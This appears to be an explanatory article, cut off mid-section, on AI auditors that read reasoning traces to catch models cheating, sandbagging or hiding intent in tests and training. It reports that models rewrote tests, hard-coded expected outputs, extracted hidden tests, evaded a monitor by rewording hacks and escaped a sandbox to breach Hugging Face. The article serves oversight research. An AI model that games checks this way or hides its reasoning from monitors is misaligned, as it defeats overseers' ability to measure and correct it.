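# Automated auditing of chain-of-thought in the evaluation of reasoning models

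## What a reasoning trace is and why evaluators read it

In automated auditing of chain-of-thought, one AI model reads the reasoning that another model wrote during a test or a piece of work and answers a set question about it, such as whether the model cheated or suspected it was being tested. The audited models are reasoning models, which are language models that write intermediate text before they answer or act. That text is the chain of thought (CoT), and the chain of thought from one run is a trace. A transcript includes the trace, the tool calls (such as running a command or opening a file) and the outputs. The model that does the reading is the auditor, though most papers call it a monitor.

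By the end of 2026, it was common for one frontier agent to monitor another. The monitor typically reviews the other agent's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release.

### How a model learns to reason in writing

Developers first train a language model to predict text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the two further steps they commonly take to turn it into a reasoning model. They fine-tune the model on long worked examples so that it learns to reason at length. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with a suite of tests. The model makes many attempts at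 each problem, each consisting of a chain of thought and a final answer. The program checks the answer and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the text of successful attempts, including the reasoning, becomes more probable and the text of failed ones less probable. Over many rounds, the model keeps whatever habits of writing tend to end in a right answer, such as splitting a problem into parts or rechecking a doubtful step.

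In the pure form of this training, nobody grades the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations, stresses this point. It compares the chain of thought to a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. A chain of thought can therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. The older technique of prompting an ordinary chatbot to "think step by step" lacks this property, because the chatbot's reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes.

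*What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes the trace as a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. For example, a model asked to sum the odd numbers below 20 might write: "1, 3, 5 up to 19, so ten numbers. Pairs make 20, five pairs, 100. Check: ten squared is 100. Good." In agent work, where the model uses tools over many steps, these notes alternate with commands and their results and can run to many pages. Korbak and colleagues collect blunt examples from earlier experiments, in which models wrote "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The last comes from an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page for the agent to find.

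People outside the company that developed a model often do not see its raw trace, which is the full text as the model wrote it. Some developers keep the raw trace private and show a summarised trace, which is rewritten and usually shorter. A summary can keep the outline of the reasoning but omit a line that an auditor needs. When something is missing from the summary, an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the model never wrote it or the summary left it out.

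Access to raw traces can come with conditions. OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process raw traces only with OpenAI's own models, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. UK AISI objected that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and that it risked correlated failures, since models from the same family may share blind spots. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who receive model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

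### Why the final answer no longer settles the matter

Suppose a model takes a science test on a computer where someone has carelessly left a file with the answers. The model can get the same score by solving the problems or by copying from the file. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and a pass earned that way is no evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure. Memorised answers cause a similar problem. Korbak and colleagues observe that failures can also be misleading when they come from a bug in the software that connects the model to its tools.

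A model can also deliberately perform below its ability in a test, which is called sandbagging. This matters most in tests of dangerous skills, where a low score is reassuring. A deliberate wrong answer may look exactly like one from a model that cannot do the task. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading traces, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

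Test results predict how a model will behave in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. An auditor can find it in the trace only if the model writes it down.

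Human readers could look for all of this, but agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses this problem at length. One OpenAI simulation covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need 9,000 hours, or more than four working years, to read them.

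Reading the chain of thought can be far more effective for an auditor than looking at actions alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Actions are enough when they are incriminating in themselves, as when an agent deletes a log it was ordered to keep, but they are much less useful when the same command could serve an honest or a dishonest purpose.

### Why a trace should carry information at all

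Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the text a model writes on the way to an answer often has much to do with the answer, though this isn't guaranteed. One reason is much stronger than the other.

The stronger one is necessity. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information cannot travel back down within that pass, so the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps can build on one another. To build further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in at the bottom layer. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text at some point. Similarly, people doing a long multiplication write down intermediate results because they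 cannot hold them all in their heads.

This argument shows only that the written tokens hold information the model uses. The claim that people can understand those tokens is separate and empirical, since a model could in principle give its words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly do not, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do. They call the two claims together the externalised reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain of thought.

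Propensity is the weaker reason. Models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it, and this habit, more than any need, may explain the blunt lines above. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's observed success comes from necessity and how much from habit. The difference matters because the next round of training can change a habit, while a limit of the architecture remains until the architecture is changed.

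The argument has gaps, most of which its proponents acknowledge. A model needs to write out only some of its reasoning, so it might write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for acts that require planning and concealment, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, but an agent with wide permissions could do serious damage in one easy step. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence of innocence when the task needed no written reasoning, even though a line in which the model announces a plan to cheat is strong evidence of misbehavior.

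### How the information could disappear

Korbak and colleagues expected four developments to threaten it.

The first is the increased use of reinforcement learning. A model's language used to be shaped mostly by data that people wrote or rated. Rewarding correct answers does not encourage a model to stay readable, and in earlier research, language models trained this way drifted away from legible English.

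Direct supervision of the chain of thought is a more obvious danger. A developer who rewards short, tidy or inoffensive reasoning may get reasoning that looks right but reflects the model's decisions less well. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its training, but concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

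Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may change its reasoning too. Over many training runs, even using an auditor to find and close loopholes in training tasks could favour models whose cheating the auditor misses.

The fourth threat is a new architecture. Some researchers are building models that reason in a latent space, passing numbers from step to step where today's models pass words. Such a model might not need to write anything. Redwood Research has proposed that companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports of "opaque serial depth", roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without readable text. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models.

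Separately from these four, Korbak and colleagues warn that later models may learn to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text on purpose.

Developers broadly accepted the analysis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, treats reading traces in its *Issue Brief* (January 27, 2026) as one layer of defence among several, which works best where a harm requires complex reasoning. It asks developers, other things being equal, to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning. It declines to recommend that companies publish raw traces, arguing that public exposure would create pressure to sanitise them. Korbak and colleagues had seen the same danger but made no recommendation either way. The argument has some merit, but it is convenient for the companies that hold the traces, and it leaves outside evaluators dependent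 on private access. It is not a reason to withhold raw traces from an evaluator bound by confidentiality.

In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a wider assessment based on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. According to the executive summary, which Taylor (2026) posted on LessWrong, the chain of thought is currently the most informative monitoring signal, and oversight of all kinds could degrade in more than twenty ways. The summary describes monitoring actions alone as the minimum level of oversight, and methods that inspect a model's internals as too immature to take over. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning.

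That forecast rested mostly on judgement, but measurements followed within months. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies. No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how often a model can follow an instruction about the content or form of its chain of thought. Better text prediction in the base model and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, which makes written reasoning less necessary. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from UK AISI's pre-release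 tests that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. By then OpenAI had reported lower monitorability in its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, in a system card that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes.

### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a question specific enough to answer, such as "Did the model open the answer file, or use its contents?" rather than "Is this model honest?" The evaluator also has to decide beforehand how to count awkward cases, such as a model that opens the file by accident and then ignores it.

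The evaluator next collects transcripts. A random sample lets the evaluator estimate how often the misconduct occurs, whereas a collection of suspicious runs shows only that it occurs. It also matters whether the transcripts contain raw or summarised traces.

The evaluator then writes instructions for the auditor that give the question, the definition of misconduct and the form of the verdict. The verdict is usually a yes or no or a score, and the evaluator often asks the auditor to cite the passage that decided it. The evaluator also chooses what the auditor sees. Running the auditor once on the actions alone and once on the actions with the trace shows how much the trace adds.

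Before anyone relies on the auditor's verdicts, the evaluator compares them with cases where the truth is known. These may come from the computer's log of who opened the file, from misconduct the evaluator deliberately provoked, or from careful human reading. Each source has its bias. For example, provoked misconduct tends to be blatant, so an auditor that catches all of it may still miss subtler cases.

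Finally, the flags go to people, sometimes after further automated review. OpenAI described such a system on October 29, 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Lightweight classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, tuned to accept some false alarms so that they miss little. An AI reviewer then reads the reasoning and tool use in what they flag, plus a random 5% of what they let through, to check the screen itself. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the screen because of the classifiers' sensitivity and go straight to the reviewer.

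### Faithfulness and monitorability

An audit of this kind does not need a faithful trace. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace describes the process that produced the answer, while monitorability is the degree to which a reader can tell from the available record whether a model did a particular thing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in much the same way and counts actions, outputs and other available evidence as part of that record.

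A trace can be unfaithful even when it is easy to tell from the run whether the model opened an answer file. Suppose the model writes, "There is an answer file here. It gives 42. I will work it out independently." It then produces a page of algebra with a fudged step near the end and concludes, "My own calculation confirms 42." The trace gives a false account of where the answer came from, because the model took it from the file and not from the algebra. But any reader can tell that the model opened the file. If the model had left out the first two sentences, an auditor with the whole transcript could still see the file being opened in the log of the model's commands.

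For this reason, some researchers have moved from measuring faithfulness to measuring monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents it as a concrete alternative and proposes easy-to-run measures of two of its aspects, legibility and coverage. In practice, a trace's monitorability always depends on the question being asked. A trace that shows whether a model opened a file may be useless for judging whether the model was holding back.

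### Recall, false alarms and rare misconduct

Two rates describe how well an auditor does on known cases. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of cases with misconduct that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without misconduct that it flags, and one minus this is the true negative rate. The probability that a particular flag is right depends on both rates and on how common the misconduct is.

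Take an invented audit of 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misconduct. The auditor has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No misconduct | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 flags, 90 (31%) are correct. The auditor wrongly flags only 2% of transcripts without misconduct, but these outnumber transcripts with misconduct 99 to 1. In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts with misconduct, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same auditor's flags would be correct 83% of the time if 10% of transcripts contained misconduct, and about 4% of the time if 0.1% did.

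Whether 31% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A human investigator can review 288 transcripts far more easily than 10,000. Korbak and colleagues point out that an auditor with many false alarms can still be useful during deployment if a flag only makes the agent retry the step, which takes little extra work. Flags would need to be correct much more often to support a published claim that a named model cheated in a named run.

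If a second auditor with the same error rates read only the flagged transcripts, it would keep 81 of the true flags and about 4 of the false ones, so 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two auditors make mistakes independently, but two models from the same family may well misjudge the same transcripts.

The arithmetic also affects estimates of how often a model misbehaves. The auditor in the example flags 2.88% of transcripts, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between recall and the false alarm rate: (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01. The correction requires accurate error rates, which are hard to get from a small trial. Ten false alarms in 500 innocent transcripts give an estimated rate of 2%, but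 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. If it were 2.88%, the auditor would be expected to raise the same 288 flags on a model that had never misbehaved, and the evaluator would have to read the flagged transcripts to tell the difference.

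## OpenAI's audit of coding models that tampered with their tests

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that made trace auditing a practical method. They studied a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass without solving. A weaker model acted as an auditor and checked for cheating, and they compared what it caught when it could read the trace with what it caught from the actions alone. In a second experiment, they made the auditor's verdict part of the training reward. The models in the study are long superseded, but OpenAI still follows the rule it drew from the second experiment, that whatever sets the reward should not have access to the trace. Anthropic follows much the same rule, and in 2026 both companies disclosed that they had broken it by accident.

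### How a model passes tests without solving the problem

The tests in a coding task run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A model that can edit files and run commands can often pass the tests without solving the problem. It can rewrite them, stop the test program before it reaches a check, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives writing code that recognises test inputs as an example of a habit a model could learn in training and carry into real use.

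Suppose the tests for a shipping-cost function cover three orders, and the model writes three special cases that return the right prices. An auditor who sees only the code might take them for fixed rates that the company charges certain customers. If the trace contains the line "The formula is too fiddly, so I'll return what the tests expect", an auditor who reads it will have little doubt that the model wrote the special cases to pass the tests.

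This is also why a weaker model can audit a stronger one. Recognising an admission is much easier than solving the task, so the auditor does not need to be able to write the shipping function. If the trace contains no admission, the auditor loses this advantage because it has to judge the code itself.

In a recent test of this kind of auditing, described in its update, Anthropic ran a key component of its reinforcement learning monitoring system on a set of realistic reward hacks, so it knew the true cases in advance. The component caught about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. That figure is a share of hacks, not of individual transcripts, so it is not a recall rate, and it does not measure false alarms.

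The monitor missed some hacks in which the model did only the part of the task that would be graded. It missed another in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. A reader who does not know the right answer is unlikely to catch that, and a weaker auditor is less likely to know the answer. The monitor also mistook one attempted hack, which used a tool in an unsupported way, for inefficiency.

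### What happens when the verdict becomes part of the reward

Once a developer has an auditor that detects cheating, the obvious next step is to penalise whatever it flags, but the penalty then depends on what the auditor can read. The reward can be written as *T* − *λF*, where *T* is 1 if the tests pass, *F* is 1 if the auditor flags the attempt, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. In the invented example below, *λ* is 1, cheating always passes the tests, and the auditor never flags honest work. It flags every cheating attempt in which the model says it is cheating, but only 30% of those in which it doesn't.

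| Behaviour | Average reward, easy task | Average reward, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cheating, with an admission in the trace | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating, with no admission | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On the easy task, the penalty works as intended, since honest work earns the most. On the hard task, silent cheating earns seven times as much as honest work. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1 on either task, so training would encourage cheating but would not favor the silent kind.

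The model's wording varies from attempt to attempt, and some attempts that cheat happen not to mention it. Those attempts score higher than those that admit it, so training reinforces them. Over many rounds, the admissions can disappear while the cheating continues, even without the model planning to hide anything.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. If honest work succeeds with probability *q* and the auditor catches silent cheating with probability *s*, honesty earns more only when the penalty *λ* exceeds (1 − *q*)/*s*. On the hard task, *λ* must exceed 3. But *s* is likely to fall as training favours cheating that the auditor misses, and a real auditor also raises false alarms, so a heavy penalty would punish a good deal of honest work.

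*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a later OpenAI report, states that rewarding traces for looking aligned can lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves, and that the company's earlier research had shown this happening. To the developer, this failure looks like success, because the auditor raises fewer flags whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it. Telling the two apart requires evidence that training has not shaped, such as a separate check of the code.

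Anthropic measured something similar without training a model. It took transcripts of hacks that its monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. A single attempt cut detection rates by 1–60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When Anthropic allowed up to ten rounds of five variants each and showed the model the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

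Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically adversarial, because it does not train its models against this monitor. That is fair, but training against a monitor would be a similar search with far more than 50 attempts, although the model would receive only a score and not the monitor's reasoning. The result is a good argument for never training against a monitor.

### Keeping the graders away from the trace

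Developers have responded by separating grading from auditing. A grader's scores shape the model, so the grader should see only the model's actions and output. An auditor may read everything, including the chain of thought, but its findings go to people, who look for the cause and fix it.

Anthropic applies this to all its monitors and alignment audits. It compares them to a machine-learning test set, which developers keep out of training so that its measurements stay accurate. When an audit finds a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it and test remedies on that. The data they finally train on comes from a third source. For a reward hack, the usual remedy is to fix the faulty reward or close the loophole in the task.

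Some problems do call for new training. In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra permissions or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalise this behaviour and give no reward for finishing the job. This removes the table's *T*, and therefore most of what a model could gain by misbehaving quietly.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also tells developers to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Together, the two instructions mean that graders have to base penalties on what the model did.

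The guidelines centre on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI proposes that a company write one before each frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese outlet IT之家. Managers responsible for a run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

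These are OpenAI's guidelines for its own conduct, and they cover training but not deployment. By November 18 it had introduced them and was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

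OpenAI has some evidence that an auditor can be useful during training without affecting the reward. It ran its expanded monitoring system on the records of the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a lenient test because OpenAI already knew what the system had to find, so a live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

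### Accidental grading of traces

The separation is hard to maintain across many training tasks that different teams build. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

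Exposing a trace to the reward code did not necessarily change the reward. A program that compares a number with a known answer would probably ignore the extra text. But in some cases the code that received the traces included preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to approve of it, and these could well have given unappealing reasoning a lower score.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of its training. Anthropic also exposed the traces of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

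Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. If 8% of samples are faulty, a random hundred will include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. If only 0.01% are faulty, the chance is about 1%. Redwood Research suggests a test that works at larger scale, in which the developer changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

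Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it finds some effect plausible. In one test, it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding information in its wording. The test does not show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a side task unnoticed, success on runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposure may have contributed to this rise, as may the model's large general gain in ability.

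When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then used a new automated system and found that it had accidentally graded traces too. It reports that this affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader involved scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or recorded attempts.

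OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did little harm, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research sets out the evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI found no distinguishable difference between the scores given by graders that saw the trace and those given by graders that did not. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. As a further check, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, deliberately grading traces in various amounts did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined. All but one of these experiments graded traces in more samples than the training of any released model had.

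This rules out a large, obvious effect, but a rare kind of statement could still have vanished. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in which a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marks down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning it, and neither the average grade nor the monitorability score would show the change. Such attempts would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood Research's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Frontier training runs are so large that even this fraction might matter.

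Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed such statements. If it did, Redwood expects that an auditor could probably still catch the model taking a damaging action. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which an auditor might never get from its actions.

### Pressure on the answer that reaches the trace

Even if a developer never graded reasoning traces, it would still train on outputs, and that training may affect the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this could happen, both taken from work by Marks and colleagues. Conditional spillover occurs because traces and answers tend to have related content. A model that has written about cheating in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in its answer, so penalising the mention also makes that reasoning less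 likely. Parametric spillover occurs because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, an effect Korbak and colleagues warned of.

The *Roadmap* gives an example similar to the coding experiment, in which penalising a model for mentioning its cheating in the output can also suppress discussion of it in the trace, even while the model goes on cheating. The result is much the same as if the developer had graded the trace directly. It is unclear whether such pressure could also lead a model to encode its reasoning.

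Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that spillover has already had a larger effect than the accidents. He guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because training has in effect optimised against the reasoning trace. He thinks this happens because the models do not strongly distinguish the thinking space from the answer and sometimes think in the answer. This is an informed guess, since both companies keep most of their training methods secret, and other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

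There is also evidence that training on outputs can leave the trace intact or even improve it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested several model families and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can raise monitorability in its early stages. The gain depended heavily on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. Better reasoning did not by itself make the trace more transparent. These results count against the idea that any pressure on outputs damages the trace. They bear less on the spillover objection, because the training rewarded correct answers regardless of how they sounded. The risk comes mainly from rewards for answers that look honest, modest or harmless, which are common in the training of commercial models.

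The harm spillover could do depends on the task. Redwood Research expects pressure on the trace to weaken mostly a model's tendency to write out its reasoning, not its need to do so. Anthropic likewise relies on this need when it argues that Mythos Preview should be significantly worse at doing complex tasks covertly than openly. Returning three expected values from a shipping function is a simple task, so the cheating that made trace auditing famous is also among the easiest to leave out of the trace.

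Models can inherit the problem too. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from previous models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, according to Redwood Research, so a fault can persist after the company has corrected the grader that caused it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by asking developers to track every later use of a misaligned model, including as a source of training data or as a grader.

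For these reasons, Redwood Research thinks critics and company staff should not focus too much on accidental grading. OpenAI now measures monitorability throughout training, which could reveal a drop whatever its cause, but only if the tests cover the kind of statement that has gone missing.

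## Audits of cheating in capability tests in 2026

A model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat when tested, and its score then depends on how the evaluator treats the runs in which it cheated. On June 26, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models, published three estimates of how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

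### What the time horizon measures

All three figures estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It is not how long a model can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). To estimate the horizon, METR runs the model on a suite of software tasks, each with a measured or estimated human completion time. It then fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

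The invented results below show why cheating can move that point so far. The model makes ten attempts at each of four tasks and cheats more often on the longer ones.

| Human time | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed honestly | Success rate if cheating is failure | Success rate without the cheating runs | Success rate if cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
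| 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of roughly 10 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, it falls to 50% at 32 hours, a figure based on two attempts. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, so any time horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task.

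Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that cheated on a task it could have solved. A model probably cheats most on tasks that are hard for it, so discarding the runs where it cheated inflates its score. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass by any means.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR discarded the cheating runs instead, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. The estimate of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

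The rule for scoring cheating determines whether the model looks ordinary or far ahead of its rivals. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it could do half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The true figure could be lower than 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR failed to detect was counted as success.

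METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. Cheating could have inflated the shared scores too, but that would make the model look stronger, so it does not undermine METR's conclusion. The larger problem is that METR had to rely on the developer's numbers for a question that its own test should have answered.

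Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to check for confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions in response. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### How evaluators find the cheating

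METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it recovered hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct harness, the software through which a model reasons and uses tools. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat, so the same model might have scored differently under different instructions.

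METR had described its basic method a year earlier in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It flagged suspicious runs in two ways, by looking for unusually high scores and by using an AI auditor. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Both methods found two cases of reward hacking, the auditor alone found two more, and the score-based method alone found another. If the methods missed cases independently, the best estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2, or six, compared with the five they found. That assumption is doubtful because a hack that raises the score only a little and resembles ordinary code could escape both methods. METR thought its counts might be a significant underestimate.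 It called the auditor crude, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions improvements to its monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also could not read every transcript by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI reviewers read each transcript. The reviewers receive the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. Each reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI's published results count a detection when the average confidence was at least 5.

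Knowing the intended solution should help a reviewer avoid the mistake of Anthropic's training monitor, which missed a wrong answer because the model stated it confidently. CAISI's reviewers also record separately whether the cheating led directly to success, which an evaluator needs to know before correcting a score. People then checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported.

### UK AISI's audit of five models

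UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts how often five models tried to cheat on cyber tasks, whether or not they succeeded. In these tasks, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks require hacking, so an auditor cannot treat it as suspicious in itself. Models are allowed to break into the target system but not into the machine that runs the test.

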